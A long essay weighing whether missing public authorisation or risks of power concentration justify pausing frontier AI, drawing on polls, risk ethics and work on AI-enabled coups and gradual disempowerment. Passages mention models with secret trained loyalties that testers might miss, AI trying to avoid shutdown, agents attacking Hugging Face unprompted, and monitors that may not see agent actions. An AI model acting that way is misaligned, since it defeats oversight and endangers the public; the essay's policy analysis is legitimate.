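In 2016 Sam Altman said that OpenAI planned to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why its founders got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released their systems "without our permission or consent". Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has objected in interviews that nobody agreed to let a handful of people decide for eight billion. In a Noema essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan sees a "democratic deficit" in how people talk about superintelligence, because they treat AI as too technical for ordinary people to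 understand and as progress that nobody may question.

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for how a chatbot should behave, but did not ask them whether anyone should build more powerful ones.

To justify a pause, the complaint needs four premises:

1. Developing frontier AI exposes people to grave consequences.
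2. Exposing people to grave consequences without authorisation wrongs them.
3. Nobody entitled to authorise this development has done so.
4. Obtaining a decision requires a pause.

The claim about grave consequences needs the least defence. Mass unemployment or attacks on hospitals and power grids would be grave enough without extinction, and the developers themselves warn of such harms. Someone who thinks frontier AI is an overrated chatbot will reject the claim, and therefore the whole argument.

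### Whether an unauthorised risk is a wrong

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its size to get an expected value. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this leaves out too much, and his *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists expected value as only one of several technical meanings of "risk". The expected value is the same whether a climber accepts a one in a million chance of death for fun or a factory imposes that chance on a neighbour, but only the neighbour has grounds for complaint.

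Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. The right must sometimes be overridden, because every driver endangers pedestrians and nobody could live in a society that forbade this. Hansson proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people endangered by cars also benefit from them, and the law makes careless drivers pay.

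Frontier AI fits less well. A few companies create the danger, most people impose no comparable danger on them, and nobody outside the companies has an enforceable claim to a share of the gains. But a government could correct much of this by limiting the danger, making developers compensate their victims and spreading the benefits widely, without asking the public whether to build AI at all. Hansson's theory therefore supports the view that imposing a risk can wrong people, but not the stronger view that only public approval can remedy that wrong.

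A risk can wrong people even if the harm never happens. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still treated the pedestrians on his route badly, and they could reasonably resent it if they found out. The same is true of a developer who takes a serious chance with other people's lives and happens to succeed.

### Consent and authorisation

If a developer needed the consent of every person at risk, a single objector could stop any important project, such as an airport, a dam or a vaccine factory. A single objector could also stop a pause, because someone with an incurable disease might refuse to wait for medicines that AI could help to discover. Since the rule would let anyone veto both development and a pause, it gives no guidance on which to choose.

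Collective authorisation requires less than the consent of everyone affected. A body that fairly represents them decides for all of them, including those who disagree, as a parliament does when it approves a motorway. The body must know roughly what it is approving and be free to refuse.

It is hard to say whom such a body should represent when the decision is about AI. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), defends the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He points out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who may vote. If a town votes against a nuclear reactor, the people downwind are never affected. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for large questions means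 nearly everyone on Earth. This suits superintelligence fairly well, though it would be absurd for a parking rule. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, makes the same demand by quoting an old proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all" (Samuel 2024, *Objection 1: "Our use is our consent"*).

No institution exists that could hold such a vote, although Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang have proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI. Goodin considers second-best arrangements, such as confining a decision's effects to the people who had a vote, or compensating outsiders. Neither would help much here, because a developer can't confine the effects of superintelligence to one country or compensate people who have died.

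Public authorisation comes in degrees, so the demand for it is neither empty nor equivalent to a permanent ban. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so governments can make a nearly global decision about a technology. Many of those governments are not democratic, but together they represent far more of the people affected than a company's board does. Even a vote in the US Congress, which represents only about 4 per cent of the world's population, would be an improvement on a decision by a few executives.

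A pause imposed on everyone also needs authorisation. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) ask researchers to consider the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk rests on ethical assumptions most people don't share, such as that humans should use technology to transcend their present limits and that the far future matters enormously. They call it undemocratic for such a field to speak for humanity. Their criticism applies equally to a researcher who would halt AI for the sake of trillions of future people and an executive who would build it for the same reason.

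The researcher and the executive are in somewhat different positions, though, because people can usually reverse a temporary halt but may be unable to reverse the release of a superintelligence.

### Whether using AI amounts to consent

Developers are accused of ignoring the public, yet millions of people choose to use their products. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51 per cent of American adults said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. Some defenders of the companies conclude that the public has already consented.

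Samuel gives three replies. Consent has to be informed, and few users know much about the downsides of AI, such as its demand for energy. People also adopt technology under pressure, as she did when she joined X because journalists were expected to be on it. And someone who agrees to use a translation program has not agreed to a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

The last reply is the best. Paying for a chatbot doesn't authorise its maker to build a superintelligence, just as buying a car doesn't authorise a motorway through the next village. The point about ignorance is weaker, because voters know little about most of the laws their representatives pass, and we don't usually call those laws unauthorised. Professional pressure also falls well short of coercion.

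Defenders of the companies also have to account for people who don't use AI, since users can't consent on their behalf. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, 48 per cent of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points since June, and 52 per cent rarely or never used it. The share who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen seven points over two years, to 63 per cent.

People can also benefit from AI and still think it harms society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 50 per cent of Americans called AI good for them personally, while 57 per cent called it bad for society. These results strongly suggest that using a product does not mean endorsing the industry's plans.

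### Earlier inventions that nobody voted on

Inventors introduced the printing press, electricity and the internet without asking the public. Samuel replies that inventors could hardly have asked before mass communication existed, and that none of these inventions threatened to wipe out humanity or make it subservient to another species. She says governments negotiated treaties on weapons that could do comparable damage, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

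Those treaties support her argument less than she suggests. Governments signed them after building the weapons, and nobody held a vote on the Manhattan Project. She also cites the Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA, which scientists arranged among themselves. That pause shows that people can stop a line of research, but not that they have usually asked the public first.

Samuel also mentions the debate about sending messages to extraterrestrials, which is closer to the case of AI. Some people think a reply could bring conquest, and others hope it would bring knowledge. Some want democratic deliberation before anyone transmits. They can reasonably want this without knowing how likely a bad outcome is, because nobody can call back a radio signal.

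Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no legislature approved them in advance, but the deaths mounted gradually and lawmakers could respond with licences, speed limits and seat belts. A society can let inventors go ahead if it will still be able to act once it sees the results. It has a much better claim to decide beforehand if the harm would be grave, hard for individuals to avoid, and impossible to undo once it appeared. Superintelligence might meet that description, but a better spreadsheet program would not.

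### What people say when pollsters ask

Polls can show whether the public seems content with what the companies are doing, though they can't authorise it. The best-known figures come from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 alongside its statement on superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported what the institute calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

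The pollsters' full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows a less lopsided result. The 64 per cent includes 30 per cent who would never allow superhuman AI. The 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. Another 11 per cent or so would leave it to normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo, and the report classes 16 per cent as ambiguous. So when Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", in a remark Hardin quotes, he was counting many people who hadn't taken his side. Even so, opponents of development under present conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one.

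Opposition to superintelligence predates the incidents of 2026. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a YouGov poll from September 2023. Three years later, Mousicos reported that over half of US voters still opposed companies building superintelligence (*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

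Views on the pace of AI have been steady too, at least within 2026. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives results from February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which asked almost the same question and got almost the same answer. By September, 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

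Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a specific congressional bill to pause AI. The evidence from other countries is weaker. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes a Russian poll that found widespread worry about losing control of AI, greatest among people over 60, but the poll didn't include a question about a pause.

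| Poll | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023; 1,118 US voters | Should regulation prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes | PC Gamer |
| September–October 2025; 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once proven safe; 16% ambiguous; 16% normally or as fast as possible | Bryson Gillette |
| February 2026; US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
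| June 2026; 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree | AI Policy Institute |
| September 2026; US voters | Do you support the Sanders–Casar bill? | 68% yes | Common Dreams |
| September 2026; 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good; 13% bad; the rest unsure or no answer | The Straits Times |
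| Autumn 2026; US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow | Labow |
| November 2026; 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears of losing control of AI justified? | 59% justified; 31% exaggerated; 10% unsure | Komsomolskaya Pravda |

These figures make it hard to argue that the public has tacitly agreed to the companies' plans, but they are a much less reliable guide to what the public would choose instead. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban, in effect a pause, on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by a wide margin. Politicians could therefore cite the same survey to claim either that a majority wants a pause or that a majority rejects one.

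Questions about China have a similar effect. In the poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of Americans, asked to choose, said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the reverse. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults that same week, found that most Americans wanted to outpace China. Most also wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

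Public opinion also changes. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after two years of becoming more so, with the sharpest drop among young adults. A legislature that had treated the polls as binding during those two years might have authorised things that the same people would now refuse.

Whether better-informed people are more opposed depends on how one measures knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and try to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured alarm. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually friendly to the industry, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted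 development.

Most people also don't ask to decide the matter themselves. Respondents to the same survey most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators or independent scientists to determine how AI develops, and technology companies came fourth. Fox News found voters split over whether Congress or the industry should steer it. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told Samuel that voters should say what direction they want society to go in and leave the details to policymakers. That seems right, so the polls support the demand that somebody accountable decide, but they don't settle what the decision should be.

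Polls also bear on whether extinction is the public's main concern. In the poll that The Pulse of NH reports, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would become unable to make decisions without it. About twice as many people say AI is moving too fast as see a high risk of extinction, so many of those who say it is moving too fast probably have other reasons, although a moderate risk of extinction may be enough for some. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 66 per cent accepted extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65 per cent accepted the concentration of power.

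### Whether elected governments have already decided

A defender of the companies can reply that polls are irrelevant because people elect governments to make such decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump refused to slow AI development in September 2026, arguing that China would gain an advantage. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* quotes a White House spokeswoman, in Czech, as saying that he was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers.

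This reply has some force, because Trump won an election and had heard the warnings. Two polls that autumn found that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but elected leaders have the authority to make unpopular decisions, such as raising taxes.

His refusal also falls short of authorisation because a national pause would ordinarily need a law, and in the United States Congress makes the laws. By early December it had not voted on the Sanders bill or its House companion. One could answer that the law permits whatever it doesn't forbid, so Congress has allowed AI development by doing nothing. That default works well for restaurants and most inventions, but the two sides disagree about whether it is good enough for something whose effects might be grave and irreversible, so the defender can't use it to settle the argument.

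The elections of November 2026 didn't settle the question of public authorisation either. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters also passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, but electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure motivated most of those votes. A candidate who opposed a data centre has no mandate to halt AI research.

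Suppose, though, that the new Congress held hearings, debated a pause and voted it down. Americans would then have made the decision through their elected legislature. Campaigners could still call it foolish, but they could no longer say that nobody had decided. The legitimacy reason would lose most of its force inside the United States until the facts changed.

The European Union has come closer to such a decision than the US government has. When its elected representatives passed the AI Act, they considered the most capable general-purpose models and chose to regulate them rather than ban them. That is fair evidence that Europeans have authorised companies to sell such models under conditions, but much weaker evidence that they have authorised anyone to build a superintelligence, which the Act was not written to decide.

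None of these governments can speak for people in other countries. A vote in Congress, for example, would not authorise American companies to expose Indonesians to a grave risk. The legitimacy reason would therefore be weaker after a national decision, but it would still support negotiating with other countries. It is doubtful that this alone could justify a national pause, since other governments might never agree and might not pause themselves.

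### Whether a decision requires a pause

Legislatures often debate an industry while it keeps operating. If Congress could decide about superintelligence in six months, and no company could do anything irreversible in that time, holding the debate would be enough, and it would be a milder measure than a pause.

A pause becomes necessary if developers might settle the question before legislators can vote on it. A company could publish a dangerous model that nobody can then recall, or set AI systems to improve their successors with little supervision. It could also make hospitals, armies and pension funds so dependent on AI that legislators are no longer free to reject it, in which case their approval wouldn't count as authorisation.

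The lack of public authorisation is therefore a reason to halt only steps that would prevent the public from deciding later, such as training systems far beyond the present ones or handing AI research over to AI. A later vote could still restrict models already in use, safety research and specialised medical software, so it doesn't justify withdrawing or stopping those now.

A pause justified by the lack of public authorisation is also limited in duration. A decision about AI would probably take longer than the seven months Cambridge needed for recombinant DNA, but the pause still has to include a way for an accountable body to reach a decision and a date by which it should.

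It seems odd to ask a legislature to pause AI until a body with standing can decide, because the legislature is such a body. If it can vote for a pause, it can presumably vote on the whole question. But legislators may not know enough yet, as Cambridge's council did not, and courts issue temporary orders for the same reason. A legislature that paused AI and then did nothing would have decided the question by neglect.

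A single company can pause its own work because the public hasn't authorised that work, but it can't call the vote that would let it start again, and its rivals may carry on in the meantime. Lack of public authorisation is therefore a better reason for a legislature to impose a pause than for a company to pause voluntarily, even though a voluntary pause needs less justification.

If developers are close to a step that would pre-empt a public decision, the lack of public authorisation is enough to justify a short, narrow pause with a procedure for making that decision, but not an indefinite general halt.

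### Without any risk of extinction

That conclusion counts against the extinction-only view only if the argument still works when nobody's survival is at stake. Suppose engineers proved that a planned superintelligence would kill no one, but within ten years it would do nearly all paid work and make most important decisions in business and government. Nobody could opt out, and after a few years the change would be irreversible. Many people might welcome such a world, but it would still be strange to say that the public had no right to be asked before a company created it, or that a few months' delay to ask them would be unjustified.

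Safety and public authorisation can each be present without the other, which is the clearest sign that authorisation matters separately. The Future of Life Institute's statement makes them separate conditions, as do the requirements for societal consensus on heritable genome editing.

A defender of the extinction-only view may answer that only the high stakes matter in this example, and that authorisation only seems important because so much depends on the outcome. High stakes are necessary, since without them the public could demand a vote on every new phone. But they can't be all that matters, because if a fair worldwide vote approved the same superintelligence, the stakes would be just as high and this objection to building it would disappear.

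Smartphones and social media are a harder case. They have changed childhood across much of the world, and nobody voted on them either. If the legitimacy reason would have justified stopping them in 2007, it might justify stopping almost anything. But legislators have been able to respond since, as Australia did when it barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Their response came too late for people who had already grown up with these technologies, so the line between harms that allow a later decision and harms that don't isn't sharp, though the harms of most inventions clearly do allow one.

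### When the public says yes

If the public approved an AI project, lack of authorisation would no longer be a reason to pause it, however dangerous it was. For example, 60 per cent of people in a worldwide referendum might accept a one in ten chance of extinction in return for the hope of a much longer life. Anyone who still wanted to stop the project would then have to appeal to the danger itself, or to limits on what a majority may do.

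A majority can't authorise killing a minority, and most constitutions protect some rights from any vote. It is less clear whether a majority may impose a risk that it shares equally. On Hansson's view, the outvoted 40 per cent would still have a complaint unless the arrangement was fair and benefited them too. Children could also complain that they had no say, and there is no way to consult people who aren't yet born.

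The legitimacy reason also applies whether the public's decision is good or bad. The public might refuse a project that was safe and would save many lives. A pause for lack of authorisation would then become a ban for as long as the refusal lasted, and the people who died waiting would include some who had voted to go ahead.

Campaigners who want a pause only because the public has not authorised AI development would lose their argument if the public did authorise it. Most Americans now say that AI is moving too fast, but most also want to stay ahead of China. If Congress asked them to choose during a crisis with Beijing, they might well choose to keep building AI.

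## Whether concentration of power is enough

Suppose engineers have solved alignment and built a superintelligence that does whatever its controller wants. The controller runs one company or one government and doesn't want to kill anybody. If only the risk of extinction could justify a pause, nobody would have a good reason to delay giving that person control of the system.

Michael Dickens, a blogger who writes on AI risk, describes such a case in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats them. If Congress orders DARPA to give up control, the programme head refuses, and Congress has even less power than the president to make him obey. Elections might continue,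 but only as long as he allowed them. Dickens expects much the same result whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system first.

The legitimacy reason doesn't cover this danger. Even if Congress authorised the programme after a full debate and most voters supported it, the head of the programme could still turn it against them.

A pause could also do more harm here than in any other case, because an aligned superintelligence might be ready to start curing people at once. If AI would have prevented every death, a one-year pause would lose the lives of about 0.8 per cent of humanity, on Barnett's figures. Suppose the controller's rule would make the rest of everyone's life worth a fifth less to them. The pause would then break even if it lowered the probability of that rule by about four percentage points (0.8 divided by 0.2). If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, the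 pause would break even at about 0.4 points.

The one-fifth figure is invented, and nobody knows how much a pause would lower the probability of lifelong domination. But if one person would otherwise control the system alone, a year spent placing it under several independent bodies might well lower that probability by more than four percentage points. The risk of lifelong domination can therefore justify a pause of about a year, even on very hopeful assumptions about medicine.

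The calculation assumes that the controller's rule lasts as long as the people under it live, so the case is close to the permanent tyranny that the wide version of the extinction-only view already accepts as a reason to pause. A better test is a regime that collapsed after sixty years. If medicine let people live for a thousand years, sixty would be a small part of their lives, and a year's delay would probably do more harm than good. If lifespans stayed close to what they are now, sixty years would cover the rest of most adults' lives, and the pause could still be worthwhile, though the wide version would rule it out.

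### Taking power without soldiers

Anyone who seizes a country has so far needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, the Assembly voted to end martial law. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag the lawmakers out.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer has to persuade them. One way they describe is for a head of state to have military and government systems built to obey him personally, whatever the law says. As the army automated, fewer people would be able to refuse an unlawful order.

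Someone at an AI company could also train a secret loyalty into systems that the army and government ministries later buy. Testers might not find it, and the systems could pass it on to any successors they helped to build. Alternatively, a few people in the company could have sole use of its most capable models for some months, and set thousands of copies to work on planning, hacking and persuasion before anyone else had anything comparable.

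Citizens who can't count on the army have sometimes overthrown governments by themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken this last resort too, since a state with good enough surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it pressured the rulers.

No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence is indirect. There is plenty of evidence that disobedient soldiers have saved governments, but much less that AI could soon replace those soldiers. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together with no person directing them, which suggests that a small staff could run a very large operation. But OpenAI hadn't wanted its agents to attack anyone, so a plotter who relied on such systems today would be taking a considerable risk. Better alignment would remove that obstacle, so the research that lowers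 the risk of extinction may also make a coup easier.

A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* thinks a messy, contested outcome is more likely than a dictatorship. Dozens of serious developers are racing in rival countries, so a clean monopoly would be surprising. The United States failed to build stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming military superiority. People once expected nuclear weapons to lead to authoritarian rule, but they didn't. Insiders often leak or sabotage plans for an illegitimate grab for power, and a data centre depends on the surrounding country for electricity and staff.

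The point about electricity and staff is a good one for the next few years, because a government can still cut off the power. The nuclear comparison is weaker. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but rulers who have them still need loyal people to search houses and collect taxes. The military superiority that failed in Iraq didn't remove that need either. Whether rivals would prevent a monopoly depends on the speed of progress. American developers usually lead one another by no more than a few months. Such a lead means little if each new model is slightly better than the last, but it could be decisive if AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

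Ordinary dictatorships end when generals desert, money runs out, or the ruler dies without a capable heir. AI security forces that obeyed their ruler would not desert, and might cost less than human ones. Rulers could still die or quarrel among themselves, so their power might not last forever, but their subjects could do little to end it sooner.

### Institutions that stop depending on people

Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and one that wants a willing army has to offer its soldiers' families something.

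AI would weaken the second reason first. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose customers to faster competitors, and states would automate for fear of other states. Young people would see little point in training for jobs that AI was about to take over, which would give employers even more reason to automate. As AI did more of the work, a larger share of tax revenue would come from it, and governments would have less need to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to advise them and to draft and interpret laws.

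Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In the milder case, people stay comfortable or even grow rich but have less and less say in where the economy goes. In the more severe case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because people who wanted to undo it would have no strikes, taxes or armies to bargain with.

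Their best evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and largely don't need to tax their citizens. These governments tend to be less responsive, and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception, because it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens for revenue, though Norway still taxes its people heavily and relies on their labor.

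Other evidence suggests the process hasn't gone far. Kulveit and colleagues report that wages and other pay have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, through several waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could also do the new jobs that automation creates. To find out whether it is, they propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

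Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind treat technology as if it drove society by itself. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and show people heading towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict, organised resistance and sudden reversals, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will react to what they think is coming.

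The criticism is fair about inevitability but overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, making resistance harder each year. Jedlička's argument also does little to discredit a pause. If people are likely to fight back, they might fight for a law halting the most advanced systems, and they would have a better chance of success while employers and governments still need them.

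Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic in *Liberalism Forever*. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth and pushing down wages, but wrongly concluded that only a new social order could help. Markets and elected governments produced the welfare state instead, and wages today are far higher than in his time. But Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes, for instance to stop someone from copying AI voters in large numbers.

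The comparison's weakness is that Marx's workers had bargaining power. Factory owners needed their labour, and governments needed them in the army. If AI made workers and soldiers unnecessary, elected governments might still look after their citizens out of habit or conviction, but much of the reason Marx was wrong would be gone.

### Workers who can't usefully strike

A strike works because the employer loses money while workers stay home. If AI could immediately take over their jobs, the employer would lose very little. Workers might lose this bargaining power without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy doubles in size while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Their total pay stays the same, but the income of those who own the machines and companies rises to 3.5 times what it was. The owners can then spend far more on lobbying, newspapers and election campaigns.

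Governments can correct some of this with taxes and cash payments, even after the damage has begun, so the loss is more reversible than a coup. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the problem to the state. Citizens who once supported the government through their taxes would depend on it for their income, and a government that wanted to silence them could threaten to stop paying. The payments would therefore need protection, perhaps in a constitution, so that ministers couldn't withhold them at will.

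A fall in bargaining power in a few occupations doesn't justify halting AI research, just as it didn't justify halting the development of power looms. It matters to the argument about concentration of power mainly because workers who could no longer strike would lose one way to resist a government or company that had become too strong.

### Whether one pause could help with everything

Dickens makes a broader argument in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026). He lists eight problems that would remain after engineers had solved alignment: misuse, harm to animals, mistreatment of AI systems, conflict that causes extreme suffering, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, seizures of power, and moral error. If even one remains unsolved, he says, the future could be catastrophic. A worldwide pause on superintelligence would give people more time to work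 on all of them.

The longer the list of problems, the lower the chance of solving them all. If people had an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem, and the chances were independent, they would have a 17 per cent chance of solving all eight. If a pause raised each chance to 90 per cent, that figure would rise to 43 per cent. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, since a fair system of government would help with several problems at once. It is also doubtful that each problem could ruin the future by itself. For example, most people could probably live well without jobs if they had incomes and a vote. Still, more time would help with every problem on the list, whereas a law on unemployment would not help prevent coups.

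Dickens argues against building an aligned superintelligence first and asking it to solve the remaining problems. The argument is that such a system must either have fixed values or be corrigible, which means that it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals. If its values are fixed, its makers have to get every important moral question right in advance, because nobody can correct the values later. If it is corrigible, the first person to gain access can use it to take over the world, and giving many people access would let some of them do enormous harm.

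In the discussion of the essay, a commenter objects that this is a false choice. A system could refuse to help anyone seize power, and yet let its values be changed through a legitimate process in which several parties have to agree. Society as a whole could then correct it, and no small group could capture it. (The commenter favours a pause or at least a significant slowdown anyway.)

Dickens answers that such a system still has some fixed values, since it must refuse to help anyone seize power and stay loyal to the process. Its makers would have to specify these values correctly the first time, and nobody yet knows how to build in any values reliably. He cites the alignment researcher Max Harms, who argues that complete corrigibility is a safer target because a system that falls slightly short of it may still accept correction, while one with slightly wrong values would defend them.

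The commenter's proposal seems the better goal, though it is no reason to hurry. Countries already entrench a few rules and leave the rest open to amendment, and entrenching a rule that five independent bodies must agree to any change takes far less foresight than writing a complete moral code. But somebody has to choose the five bodies, keep one party from capturing them, and check that the system obeys them and has no secret loyalty. None of these arrangements exists yet, and if a company were about to finish a superintelligence, a pause would be the obvious way to make time to set them up.

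Another commenter thinks the remaining difficulty is purely political. A superintelligence aligned with a good person would deal with every danger on the list in the way that person would want on reflection, so what matters is who controls it when it starts. Dickens agrees that this would work in principle, but sees "basically zero chance" that good people would win the struggle for control, because people who crave power would fight harder for it. That is probably too pessimistic, since decent people have sometimes won wars and elections. But a plan that depends on the winner's character is a poor one, and countries have constitutions so that they don't have to rely on the character of their leaders.

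Dickens admits that a worldwide pause would be hard to achieve, and he isn't confident that campaigning for one is the best use of anyone's effort. But he thinks a pause would be easier than solving every problem on his list in a short time. This depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it were thirty years away, people could work on the problems without a pause.

### Measures short of a pause

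Competition law is the usual remedy for a company that has grown too powerful, and Goldstein and Salib point to the break-up of Standard Oil. They add that the market also limits such power, because an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. These remedies suit a company that dominates the sale of chatbots, but competition law would be too slow for one that could gain decisive power in months. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, and the Supreme Court didn't order the break-up until 1911. Standard Oil also had no means of defying the court, and competition law can't restrain a government.

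Splitting a leading developer into several smaller ones would reduce the danger of monopoly. But each developer would have more rivals, which might speed up the race and increase the danger that someone builds an unsafe system.

Public ownership of AI companies would stop a few shareholders from controlling the technology, but somebody would still have to run it, and the DARPA official in Dickens's case is a public employee. Public ownership would be safer if it gave citizens a share of the profits and divided control among bodies that could block one another. But a share of the profits may not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

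A government could instead require companies to give everyone access to the best systems. If each person had an equally capable assistant, no one could easily dominate the others. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sketches how this might work. Everyone first receives an assistant well short of superintelligence. The developer then repeatedly releases a slightly better model to everyone, keeping each improvement small enough that the new model couldn't defeat all the existing ones together. A developer that kept a new model to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win.

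Dickens gives the plan a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. Wide access would reduce concentration but also put dangerous abilities in the hands of terrorists, and if attacking is easier than defending, everyone else's assistants might not be able to stop them. Many powerful systems with conflicting goals could also start wars or try to coerce one another by threatening extreme suffering. The plan also works only if AI advances slowly, which would require a binding international agreement, monitoring of computer chips, and some way to shut down a developer who broke the rules. Dickens observes that these are most of what a pause would require. *By Strong Default* adds that the best models run on supercomputers, which few people could own.

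Audits could address some routes to a coup. Inspectors could test models for secret loyalties, record how a company's senior staff use its most capable systems, and make sure that no executive can alter a model's training alone. These checks would cost far less than a pause, and governments should require them whether or not they pause development. But the checks depend on inspectors being able to find what a skilled insider has hidden. OpenAI's outside reviewers had trouble confirming even that its monitors could see everything its agents did.

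Limits on government use are the most direct protection against rulers. Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, told Persuasion about a Defense Department contract for frontier AI that restricted the technology's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill people with no human involvement. The department kept almost the same terms when it expanded the contract in July 2025. A senior official reviewed them that autumn, and they have since become a matter of public dispute. A contract is a weak safeguard because the government can renegotiate it or find another supplier. A statute would be stronger as long as courts could enforce it against the people who command the army.

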